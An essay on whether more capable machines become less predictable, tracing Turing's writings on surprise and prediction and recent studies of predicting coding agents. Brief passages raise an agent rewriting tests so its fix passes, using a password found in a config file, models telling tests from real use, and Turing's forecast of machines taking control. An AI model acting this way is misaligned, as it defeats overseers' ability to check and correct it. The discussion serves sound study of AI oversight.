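# Whether more capable machines become less predictable, and what Turing's remarks support

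## What does it mean to predict a machine?

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician whose work founded the theory of computing. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often credit him with the view that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power. *AI regulation*, an essay from the law firm Freshfields, says he thought a powerful enough machine could outpace his own limited calculations and surprise him. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) remarks that the builders of chatbots seem as puzzled by their behaviour as everyone else, and adds that Turing "anticipated the unexpected behaviors". Both interpret Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game of typed questions and answers. Whether or not Turing held this view, its truth matters a good deal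 to people who worry about the risks of AI.

To stop or overrule a machine in time, an operator needs some idea of what it is about to do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name, treats prediction as a precondition of both control and safety. In that paper's account, the safe course is to run a system only where the operator can foresee that harm is unlikely. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claimed to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. If machines become less predictable as their capability (how well and how widely they perform tasks) increases, oversight will work worst on the machines that need it most. If they become more predictable, much of that worry goes away, though a perfectly predictable machine can still do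 harm.

Complete predictability would be a strange goal. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that people use these systems partly to get results they could not have produced themselves. For example, a programmer who could foresee every line an AI would write would not need to ask for the code.

### Predictable by whom, and with what?

A computer can follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable, because determinism is different from predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls a world deterministic if the way things are at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that comes after. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence whose unlimited powers would let it know every force and position in nature and predict the whole future from them. For predictors with finite powers, the encyclopedia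 describes determinism and predictability as "not logically connected at all". In chaotic systems, for instance, tiny initial differences grow into large ones, which can defeat any reasonable finite predictor even when nothing happens by chance.

A simpler case is the digit of pi at decimal place 10³⁰. It is fixed, but without a calculation far beyond present computers, nobody can guess it with better than a one-in-ten chance of being right. By contrast, a casino can predict quite accurately what a roulette wheel will earn this year, even though it can't predict where the ball will land tonight.

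So predictability is a relation. It holds between a machine, a predictor, the information and computing the predictor has, and the question asked. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns this into a definition. Take a family of predictors, *F*, and a budget *b* that limits their computing, data and time. The unpredictability *Q* of a system is the average penalty that the best predictor within the budget still pays:

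*Q* = min over *p̂* in *F_b* of E[ *S*( *p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v* ) ]

Here *i* is the task, *s* the system and *u* the user. *V* stands for how well things turn out, *p̂* for the predictor's probabilities, *v* for the actual result, and E for the average over cases. *S* is a scoring rule that penalizes the gap between forecast and result. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

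If a system succeeds 70% of the time, purely at random, the best forecast is always 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, however much computing power the predictor has. If the system is deterministic, some computable predictor has zero error, but finding it may be intractable. *Q* is also zero for a system that always succeeds or always fails, because one constant guess is always right. So if a machine became good enough at what its user wants, its results would become predictable, even if its steps were baffling.

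Predicting a machine depends as much on the predictor's information as on its computing power. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. Nearly all of system A's failures are due to bends in the road, so a passenger with a map can tell which journeys to avoid. System B's failures depend on fog. For C and D the passenger has to know about both, and E and F fail in patterns that no simple formula based on bends and fog can capture. *PredictaBoard* (2025), which tests how well predictors can foresee a language model's errors, limits the predictor's computing and may withhold the model's answers from it. An engineer who can inspect a system's workings is better placed to predict it than an outsider who has only a record of inputs and outputs. Predicting from such a record alone is known as black-box prediction.

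### What a language model does

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) contrasts them with Microsoft Word, which does what its engineers built it to do. Nobody writes out a language model's behaviour as instructions. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training produces the model's behaviour. An algorithm runs the network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, and adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, when it makes mistakes. Developers then refine the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

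The number of weights is the usual measure of a model's size. Computing power, or compute, means the operations and storage available to a machine, in training or in use. The first stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The engineers know the training procedure and data, but they cannot trace a given answer back through all the numbers that contributed to it.

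A trained model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable, but in practice does not. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that scores at temperature zero still varied from run to run, in some cases more than at the ordinary setting. They attribute this to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way servers batch requests and split work between processors.

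Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This takes more compute when the model is used and improves results on hard problems. An agent is a model connected to tools and to controlling software, called a scaffold, that lets it act, see what happened and act again. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, has 500 real issues from public software projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests.

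### One bug, five predictions

One of those 500 tasks concerns Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its floatformat function, which rounds numbers for display, was losing digits from high-precision numbers. The fix is one line long. Suppose someone gives this bug to a coding agent and asks a colleague to predict what the agent will do. The colleague could fairly ask what exactly they should predict.

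Predicting a machine might mean predicting its next step, such as which file an agent will open or which line it will type. Yampolskiy's claim is about this kind of prediction, called action prediction, which is already hard for coding agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times on every task in the benchmark, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs of the same agent on the same bug tended to diverge early, often within the first few percent of the tokens. The small differences then grew into different strategies, so someone who had studied nine of the runs could not have predicted the tenth step by step.

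An agent's steps are easier to predict in broad terms than in detail. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 147,002 recorded runs by four combinations of model and scaffold in *Continue or Restart?*. In their largest set, the agent had already run a test in 87.5% of the runs still going at 20,000 tokens, and had edited code in 32.8% of them.

Predicting an outcome here means predicting whether the bug will end up fixed, without predicting the steps. Someone playing chess against a much stronger opponent can likewise predict the loss without predicting the opponent's moves. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) examined one agent's repeated attempts at 45,769 tasks, with an average of 4.8 attempts per task. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks every time and 32.5% never. The other 17.7% had mixed results, so for more than four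 bugs in five, every attempt had the same result as the first. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same clustering in all four of their settings.

Other agents are less steady. In the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model, solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its result varied between attempts on 37.4% of the tasks. For the larger and more successful Devstral-2, that share was 27.1%. These results don't establish that stronger agents are steadier, because the two ran on different scaffolds and Al-Haque and Johnson used other tasks. Much of the variation averages out over a whole benchmark. When the same agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times, its best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points.

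A manager with a long queue of bugs needs to know which ones the agent will get wrong, and how. This is failure prediction, and guessing badly costs money. In the data behind *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), 12.4% of all compute went on 55 tasks that no agent solved. Al-Haque and Johnson trained a program to predict success from fixed features of a task, without watching the agent. Given one task that the agent solved and one that it did not, the program ranks the pair correctly about 86% of the time (an AUC, the standard measure of such ranking, of 0.863). The features that mattered most were how scattered the correct repair was and how large the project was. A manager with a new bug does not yet have the correct repair, so cannot use the first of these. A short repair also does not guarantee success. The floatformat bug needs only one line, and three of the agents in *Beyond Resolution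 Rates* failed on it, while an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet fixed it with a single edit.

Predicting which attempt at a given bug will fail is much harder than predicting which bugs are difficult. Srinivasan and colleagues tested several kinds of predictor on tasks that the agent solved in some attempts and failed in others. Each predictor compared a successful attempt with a failed one after 20,000 tokens, when the agent had usually read files and run tests. The predictors scored about 0.50, no better than chance. The most elaborate was a small language model with 0.6 billion weights, so a stronger predictor might find a signal that these missed. In 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and threshold that the researchers tried, letting a run continue solved more tasks, at a lower average cost, than stopping it on a predictor's warning and starting again.

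Capability forecasting predicts what an agent that does not exist yet could do, such as whether next year's model would fix the floatformat bug. That agent has no runs to watch or scores to extrapolate, so the forecast has to rely on facts about its ingredients and about other agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) borrows a method from examination research that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. It computes agents' ability and tasks' difficulty from their features, so it can predict results for an agent or task that has no test data. The agent's features are the language model and scaffold it uses. This should work for a new pairing of a familiar model and scaffold, but less well for a model unlike any before it. A company planning such a model wants the forecast before it pays for the training, so it has to work from quantities like the compute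 and data it intends to use.

That leaves predicting what an agent will do in situations nobody has tested. Every run counted so far was an attempt at a benchmark task, marked by automated tests. An agent working inside a company might find that the tests themselves are wrong, or that a configuration file holds the password to the customer database. If none of the benchmark runs involved such a situation, even a precise solve rate doesn't help predict whether the agent will rewrite the tests so that its repair passes, or use the password. Bengio and colleagues note that a pop-up advertisement can be enough to derail an agent's task. They also report that models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes it harder to settle the question with more tests. The company can add the password file to its test suite, but that would only show how the agent handles password files,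 not how it handles other untested situations.

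## What did Turing write about predicting machines?

Turing wrote about predicting machines in six pieces between 1947 and 1952: a lecture, a laboratory report, the 1950 paper, two talks from 1951 and a radio discussion. In most of them he was answering the same objection, that a computer can only do what people tell it to do. The objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. As Turing quotes her, the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". He thought this was a fair account of how people used computers at the time, but he didn't think people had to use them that way. He made most of his remarks about surprise and prediction while arguing this point.

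### Instructions that change themselves

On 20 February 1947 Turing spoke to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory. The text comes from a typescript headed *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* and is in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of his writings edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland. Copeland knows of no earlier public lecture that mentions computer intelligence.

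Turing said people would at first give such machines only jobs they had thought out in detail, so that the user "fully understands what in principle is going on all the time". The programmer would build in checks, such as an equation the numbers should satisfy, and if a check failed, the machine would stop and display a code for it. Even then, Turing expected it to be hard to know how accurate the answers were. Someone doing a long calculation by hand can usually judge the accuracy by common sense, but the ACE's users would need mathematicians to prove a limit on the error. They could instead repeat the job several times with different random rounding and see how far the answers spread, but he considered this wasteful and inconclusive.

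Near the end he asked whether people had to use machines this way. He imagined a machine whose instructions could modify themselves. After a while they might have "altered out of all recognition", but the machine might still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps even getting the results its builders originally wanted much more efficiently. In that case, Turing said, its progress "had not been foreseen when its original instructions were put in". He compared it to a pupil who has learnt a lot from his master and added more by his own work, and he felt "obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence". In this example nobody foresaw the machine's method, though its builders might have foreseen the results.

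Turing had made a similar point in a letter to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, probably in 1946. He wrote that people would first use the ACE in "an entirely disciplined manner", which would leave it without originality, but that its construction did not oblige them to use it that way. It could also try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them. So whether users could foresee what the machine would do depended on the instructions they gave it, and it could surprise them without being redesigned or made bigger.

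The 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, which Turing wrote for the National Physical Laboratory and never published, went further into how a machine might learn. He described networks of simple neuron-like units, connected at random, which an outside trainer could organise by switching connections on and off. He wanted to simulate one on a computer, let it run, and then break in like an "inspector of schools" to see how it was getting on. Another design in the report learned from two signals, which he called pleasure and pain. *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (Proudfoot, 2014) explains that the machine made tentative entries in its own table of instructions, which a pain signal cancelled and a pleasure signal confirmed. Turing hoped that wrong behaviour would "tend to become rare". A teacher of such a machine can expect it to improve in general without knowing which entries will produce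 the improvement.

Turing's report closes with a section on intelligence as an "emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can "explain and predict its behaviour", or if it seems to have little underlying plan, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people could therefore fairly disagree about the same machine because one of them had worked out its rules. People who quote the remark for its mention of prediction can easily miss the condition about an underlying plan. A machine that typed random digits would be very hard to predict, but nobody would be tempted to call it clever, because it would seem to have no plan.

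### The 1950 paper

Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in the October 1950 issue of the philosophy journal *Mind*. The paper contains his most confident statements both that people can predict machines and that they can't.

He first defined a discrete-state machine, which moves by sudden jumps from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of its three positions. The whole machine fits in a small table:

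| Lever | Next position, from 1 | Next position, from 2 | Next position, from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Holding the wheel | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the lamp lights at position 3, the wheel starts at position 1 and nobody touches the lever, the lamp will light after two seconds and then every three seconds. Given the starting state and the inputs, Turing wrote, it seems "always possible to predict all future states". This reminded him of Laplace, but he called his own kind of prediction "rather nearer to practicability". In the universe as a whole, he wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors do not grow like that in a discrete-state machine. Even for a real machine, he said, reasonably accurate knowledge of its current state gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its state any number of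 steps later.

Digital computers are discrete-state machines, but they have far more states than the wheel. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester University had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, or roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. He defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of its number of states, which gives 165,000 for the Manchester computer and about 1.6 for the wheel. Turing still thought prediction was possible with so many states. He wrote that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could predict what another such machine would do, and could then mimic it so well that an interrogator could not tell them apart.

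Some questions about a machine's future are harder than asking for its state after a given number of steps. Replying to an objection based on mathematical logic, Turing described one such question, whether a machine with a given specification will ever answer "Yes" to anything. A computer must sometimes get this question wrong or never answer it, even with unlimited storage and time. This is a limit on predicting machines, and Turing had proved a version of it in 1936. In the 1950 paper, though, he considered whether the limit made people superior to machines. He did not use it to argue that machines become harder to predict as they grow.

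He also considered the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities instead of separate states. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could give "the right sort of answer". For example, if asked for the value of pi, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

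### "Machines take me by surprise"

People who credit Turing with a view about unpredictability most often have in mind his reply to Lovelace. He considered a version of her objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and answered, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

The Freshfields essay attributes Turing's surprise to the power of the machine. But Turing wrote that he was surprised because he did too little calculation, or did it "in a hurried, slipshod fashion, taking risks". He might, for example, assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, then forget the assumption by the time he finished the experiment, so that the result surprised him. This example doesn't depend on how powerful the machine is, and a more careful person using the same equipment would have been surprised less often.

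The end of Turing's reply gives a reason for surprise that doesn't depend on carelessness. Knowing a fact doesn't mean knowing all its consequences, though Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume it does. Someone who knows a machine's rules still has to work out what it will do, and Turing thought people undervalued that work. A machine can therefore surprise the person who wrote its instructions while following all of them.

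Turing's boldest statement about unpredictability comes later, in reply to the argument that human beings can't be machines because nobody could write down a complete set of rules for how a person behaves. He answered that failing to find such laws does not show that there are none. If observation could always uncover laws of this kind, someone should be able to watch a discrete-state machine and learn to predict it within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". His counterexample was a small programme running at Manchester, which used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He would "defy anyone" to learn enough about the programme from its replies to predict its answers to untried numbers.

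This challenge is to predict the machine's replies from its inputs and outputs alone. Someone who had the programme could work out any reply, as Turing's account of discrete-state machines implies. The programme is also tiny, which would make it an odd example if Turing had wanted to show that machines are unpredictable because they are powerful.

### Teaching a machine

In the last part of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing discusses how to build a machine that could play the imitation game. He guessed that it would need up to about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of programme a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a simple programme that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards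 and punishments.

Builders who use this method lose some understanding of their machine. Turing wrote that people who use a computer for ordinary calculation try to keep a clear mental picture of its state at each moment, whereas the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In the same sentence, he added that the teacher may still be able "to some extent to predict his pupil's behavior". He expected both to be most true in the later education of a machine that started from a well-tried design. *Language processing in humans and computers* has some justification for saying that he anticipated the unexpected behaviour of chatbots, since the engineers who train language models are in much the same position as the teacher he described.

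Turing wrote that most of the programmes people could put into a computer would make it do something "that we cannot make sense of at all", or that looks completely random. So an incomprehensible machine is easy to make. He thought intelligent behaviour "presumably consists in a departure from the completely disciplined behaviour" of ordinary computation, but only a slight one, which does not lead to random behaviour or pointless loops. He added that learning would make a machine fallible in a fairly natural way, because learned processes do not give completely certain results, and "if they did", he wrote, "they could not be unlearnt."

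Turing also thought it wise to give a learning machine a random element. He gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic search would try 51, 52 and so on until it reached 81, which is the square of 8 + 1. A random search doesn't need to keep track of what it has tried, and it can't get stuck for long in a large region with no solutions. He had already pointed out that an observer usually can't tell whether a machine has a random element, since one that made its choices from the digits of pi would look much the same.

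### The talks of 1951

Turing came closest to the wording popularly attributed to him in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk that the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951. "We must not always expect to know what the computer is going to do," he said. He told listeners to be pleased when it surprises them, as a teacher is when a pupil does something nobody explicitly taught him. This is advice about what to expect from a machine that thinks, and "not always" is a much weaker claim than "never".

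In the talk, Turing returned to Lovelace's statement that the machine can do whatever we know how to order it to do. People are tempted to add the word "only", but Turing thought that would make the statement false. He agreed that a machine can only do what we actually order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But when we give the orders, we may not know "what the consequences of these orders are going to be". Similarly, someone who plants a seed does not need to understand germination, since "the plant comes up whether one understands or not". If a programme did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

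The seed comparison suits Turing's purpose better than he spelled out. A gardener who knows nothing about how germination works can still predict quite well that a bean will produce a bean plant, and roughly when, though not where each leaf will grow.

In the same talk, Turing said that a computer running a programme is "completely determined", but that to imitate a brain it has to appear to have free will. Its designers could make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Turing did not think they needed to, because it is not difficult to design machines that look random "to anyone who does not know the details of their construction". As with the Manchester programme, the unpredictability depends on what the observer knows.

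In another talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing proposed that a schoolmaster should educate the machine without any detailed knowledge of its inner workings. He meant this as a safeguard on the experiment, not as a forecast that nobody would understand intelligent machines. A teacher who knew the mechanism could choose lessons that made the machine build itself up into a form planned in advance. Turing called that a gross form of cheating, nearly as bad as hiding a man inside. He added that real experimenters would not bother with the safeguard in the early stages.

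Turing again wanted a random element, this time a tape of random 0s and 1s that the machine would use in making its choices. Its experiences would then no longer completely determine its behaviour. He thought the experimenter could also use the tape to control the machine. Suppose the experimenter fakes ten of the choices and the machine turns out well. Each choice has two equally likely values, so about one machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would make the same ten choices by chance. At least that proportion of machines with unfaked tapes should therefore develop as far as the faked one.

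The talk ends with a passage that AI-risk writers often quote. Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not say here whether anyone could predict the machines. In a way, he was himself predicting what they would bring about, without knowing how they would do it.

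### The discussion of 1952

Turing's last broadcast on the subject was a conversation with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952, according to Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The Third Programme broadcast it on 14 and 23 January as *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952).

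Here Turing returned to his idea of 1948. Proudfoot quotes him as saying that if people can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, they regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. He also told the others that computing machines "aren't really infallible at all". He said that a machine that learned from a teacher might develop something like human emotions, another trait that the teacher might produce unintentionally. IEEE Spectrum quotes him as calling such emotions "a sort of by-product of genuine teaching".

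Newman said it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester machine find the best chess move by analysing every possible variation, but running it would take thousands of millions of years. Copeland's introduction to Turing's 1950 paper quotes Turing's reply that this time factor "is the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty". Newman's routine is an example of a programme whose author understands every instruction and still has no idea what move it will choose.

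### Did he connect unpredictability with computing power?

In the 1950 paper and the two talks of 1951, Turing never says that people can no longer predict machines once the machines have enough computing power. Two passages in the 1950 paper could suggest it. In one, Turing answers the claim that a machine could never have as much "diversity of behaviour" as a man. This, he says, "is just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity". More storage therefore allows more varied behaviour. Turing made the same point in his 1947 lecture, explaining that machines had never had any discretion because they had so little storage. But more varied behaviour need not be less predictable. A jukebox with ten thousand records has far more variety than one with ten, yet anyone who can read the labels can predict both equally well.

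The other passage compares a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron arriving from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a big enough pile, the disturbance is likely to grow until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are like the small pile and respond to an idea with less than one idea on average. A few are "supercritical" and respond with a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine. The comparison links size with a change in behaviour, but Turing said that it was not meant as a convincing argument and classed it among "recitations tending to produce belief". He also never said that a supercritical mind is harder to predict, and it is not difficult to foresee what happens to an oversized pile.

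But Turing repeatedly played down raw computing power. He wrote in 1950 that the problem of building a thinking machine "is mainly one of programming". The machines would need more storage, but it was "probably not necessary to increase the speed of operations of the machines at all", because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he estimated that imitating a brain would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. The computer would not need to be more complicated, because all the complication would go into the programme. He compared this to two men writing their autobiographies. The one with the more eventful life needs more paper and has to think harder about what to write, but he doesn't need a more sophisticated kind of paper. The exchange with Newman shows that Turing did not dismiss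 speed altogether. By 1952 he was treating the time a method takes as the main technical obstacle to getting useful work out of a machine, though not to predicting it.

*Can Digital Computers Think?* connects prediction with the computing power of the predictor, not of the machine being predicted. Turing said that for one computer to imitate another machine, it needs enough storage to work out what that machine will do, and it must also be fast enough. He set the same two requirements in the 1950 paper. So a bigger computer is better at predicting machines. The popular claim that more capable machines become less predictable needs a further premise, that the machines people want to predict will outgrow the computers and people predicting them.

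### A part of intelligence, or a matter of how we see it?

Readers still disagree about how Turing thought surprise and intelligence were related. He might have meant that a machine must be unpredictable to be intelligent, or only that people stop calling a machine intelligent when they can predict it. On the stronger reading, any really intelligent machine would have to be somewhat unpredictable to its makers, and the popular attribution would be at least partly right.

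Several passages support the stronger reading. In 1947 Turing felt obliged to call a machine intelligent when it progressed further than anyone had foreseen. In 1950 he described intelligence as a slight departure from disciplined behaviour, which sounds like a property of the machine. In 1951 he was inclined to credit a machine with originality when it did something interesting that its programmer had not anticipated.

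Proudfoot argues that when Turing called intelligence an emotional concept, he meant what philosophers now call a response-dependent one, whose application depends partly on how people react. Colour and beauty are the usual examples. On some accounts, an object is red only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, a machine would be intelligent only if it appeared so to a suitable observer. She reads the imitation game as a test of this kind because its result depends on whether the interrogator is fooled. On her reading, intelligence is still real and the machine's own properties still matter, since Turing said that the judgement depends on the object as well as on the observer's state of mind.

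If she is right, a machine could lose its reputation for intelligence because someone learned to predict it, without the machine itself changing. Her reading fits the 1948 report and the remark about donkey-work better than the stronger reading does. It fits the 1947 and 1951 passages less well, though even there Turing wrote about what one is "obliged to regard" or what he would be "inclined to say".

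In his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, Copeland argues that Turing offered the imitation game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition, and points out that in the 1952 discussion Turing said he did not want to give a definition. Passing the test is good evidence that a machine thinks, but a thinking machine could still fail by being too unlike a person. Turing's unwillingness to define thinking is another reason to be cautious about reading him as making unpredictability a necessary condition for it.

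The universality argument in Turing's 1951 broadcast is the strongest evidence against the stronger reading. Turing argued that a digital computer could behave like a brain because it can imitate any machine "whose behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation". He admitted that the brain might not be such a machine. Nobody knew how to do the calculation, and the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics ruled it out even in theory. But Turing's case for thinking machines assumed that the calculation was possible. If it is, human brains think and are predictable in principle, so thinking cannot require being unpredictable in principle. At most, it could require that observers have not done the calculation.

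## Do Turing's arguments show that more computing power makes machines less predictable?

Turing never set out the popular claim as an argument, so testing it means building the argument for him. One version that would work is:

1. To predict a machine, someone has to work out what it will do, either from its rules or from its past behaviour.
2. The more computing power a machine has, the more there is to work out.
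3. Beyond some amount of computing power, there is more to work out than anybody can manage.
4. Therefore nobody can predict a machine with more computing power than that.

Turing clearly believed that predicting a machine's behavior takes work, but he may not have given any reason to think that this work must grow with the machine's power until nobody can do it.

### Surprise, learning and taking control

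Turing's reply to Lovelace shows that someone can know all of a machine's rules and still fail to foresee what it does, for lack of time or care. It doesn't show that machines become less predictable as they gain computing power. Suppose a computer is adding a thousand figures and its owner has ten seconds to guess the total. The owner will almost certainly fail, but the total would be just as hard to guess if the computer were a million times faster. The difficulty depends on how much calculation the programme requires, so a supercomputer that only prints zeros is easier to predict than either of these computers.

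People can also choose to keep a powerful machine predictable. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing described how mathematicians of the time planned a computer's whole procedure in advance, much as officers plan a military operation. They wanted as little doubt as possible about what would happen.

Turing also said that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was happening inside it, but might still partly predict its behaviour. *Turing* (2014), an overview of his legacy, goes further and takes him to mean that the machine will make changes its teacher could not know about or predict.

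Turing also explained how a machine's rules can change when they are supposed to describe everything it will do. He wrote that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for a while, while the rules that govern the learning stay the same. So someone who had those fixed rules and a complete record of the lessons could calculate what the machine had become, unless it made random choices. The teacher is ignorant because he hasn't done this calculation, and this can happen with quite a small machine.

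The passage about machines taking control is itself a prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes it together with Turing's estimate that the prospect was "remote" but "not astronomically remote". He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In the same broadcast as that estimate, Turing said people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", which would work only if people could predict those moments.

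### The Manchester programme, with numbers

The small programme at Manchester is a better candidate, because Turing thought nobody could learn to predict it from its replies even in a thousand years. He first used the example on 27 October 1949, in a philosophy seminar where the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi said that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the notes of the discussion, records Turing's reply that it would be impossible to find the programme inside "quite a simple machine", and that people were in the same position with the brain. *Turing's Wager?* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2023) points out that in 1949 and again in 1950 he used the example only to show that undiscovered laws may exist.

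An observer might fail to identify the programme from its replies for either of two reasons. The replies might contain too little information, in which case no amount of computing would help, or they might contain enough but extracting it might take more computing than anyone has. Turing gave enough figures to work out which reason applies here.

Suppose that one of Turing's "units of storage" is a single binary digit, or bit. Then 1,000 units can hold at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different programmes, which is about 10³⁰¹. A sixteen-figure decimal number is one of 10¹⁶ possibilities, so each reply carries at most log₂(10¹⁶) ≈ 53 bits of information. Dividing 1,000 by 53 gives just under 19, so 19 replies could in principle identify the programme. If the wrong programmes answer more or less at random, about 10¹³ of them would still match the first 18 replies, but the expected number matching all 19 is about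 0.001. At two seconds a reply, the machine would produce 19 replies in 38 seconds.

Some wrong programmes would take longer than that to rule out because they differ from the right one on only a few inputs, but such near-copies are still good enough for prediction. A programme that gives the wrong reply to 1% of numbers has a chance of 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰⁵, of matching 70,000 replies to numbers picked at random. Even with 10³⁰¹ candidates, it is very unlikely that any programme that bad would match them all. The machine could produce the 70,000 replies in about 39 hours, and any programme that matched them all would almost certainly predict the replies to at least 99% of the untried numbers correctly.

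The observer has plenty of information but far too little computing power to find a matching programme by testing the candidates. A computer that tested a billion billion programmes every second for a thousand years would get through about 3 × 10²⁸ of them, a negligible fraction of the 10³⁰¹ possible programmes.

The size of a unit and the meaning of "figure" are both assumptions. Copeland and Proudfoot take a unit to be a 40-bit line on the cathode-ray tube used as the computer's fast memory. A third possibility is that a unit is one instruction, which took up half a line on that machine.

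| What one unit holds | Total bits | Possible programmes | Fewest replies that could single one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 19 |
| One instruction (20 bits) | 20,000 | about 10⁶⁰²¹ | 377 |
| One line (40 bits) | 40,000 | about 10¹²⁰⁴¹ | 753 |

With 40-bit units, the machine would need 25 minutes instead of 38 seconds to give enough replies, and the search would be even more hopeless.

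Turing's writings suggest that each unit was a single bit. He measured storage in binary digits throughout the 1950 paper, and *The Forms of Storage Used* does the same for the next Manchester computer. *The Pilot Machine* lists the fast memory of the machine he had in 1950 as four tubes of 32 lines each. A programme of 1,000 lines would have needed nearly eight times that much memory and spilled onto the slower magnetic store, so Turing probably wouldn't have called it a "small programme".

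Copeland and Proudfoot, however, suspect that the programme imitated a wartime cipher machine such as the German army's Tunny. A ten-wheel version of Tunny needs 403 bits just to record the wheel patterns. If each unit of storage held one bit, that would leave room for only 29 instructions.

Copeland and Proudfoot also treat the sixteen figures as binary in an example of how the programme might have encrypted a message. Each reply would then carry 16 bits, and 63 replies could be enough (2,500 with 40-bit units). But an observer could try all 65,536 possible inputs in a day and a half. Turing's thousand years would then make no sense, unless each reply also depended on earlier inputs, as in Tunny, which turns some or all of its wheels after every character. With decimal figures, trying every input would take more than 600 million years.

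Modern ciphers rely on the same gap between information and computing. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the traffic on the internet, scrambles data in blocks of 128 bits using a public method and a secret key, often also 128 bits long. A cheap chip can run the cipher. Two known pairs of input and output are nearly always enough, in principle, to identify the key, but a computer testing a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. The cipher is secure only as long as nobody finds a much faster method than trying keys.

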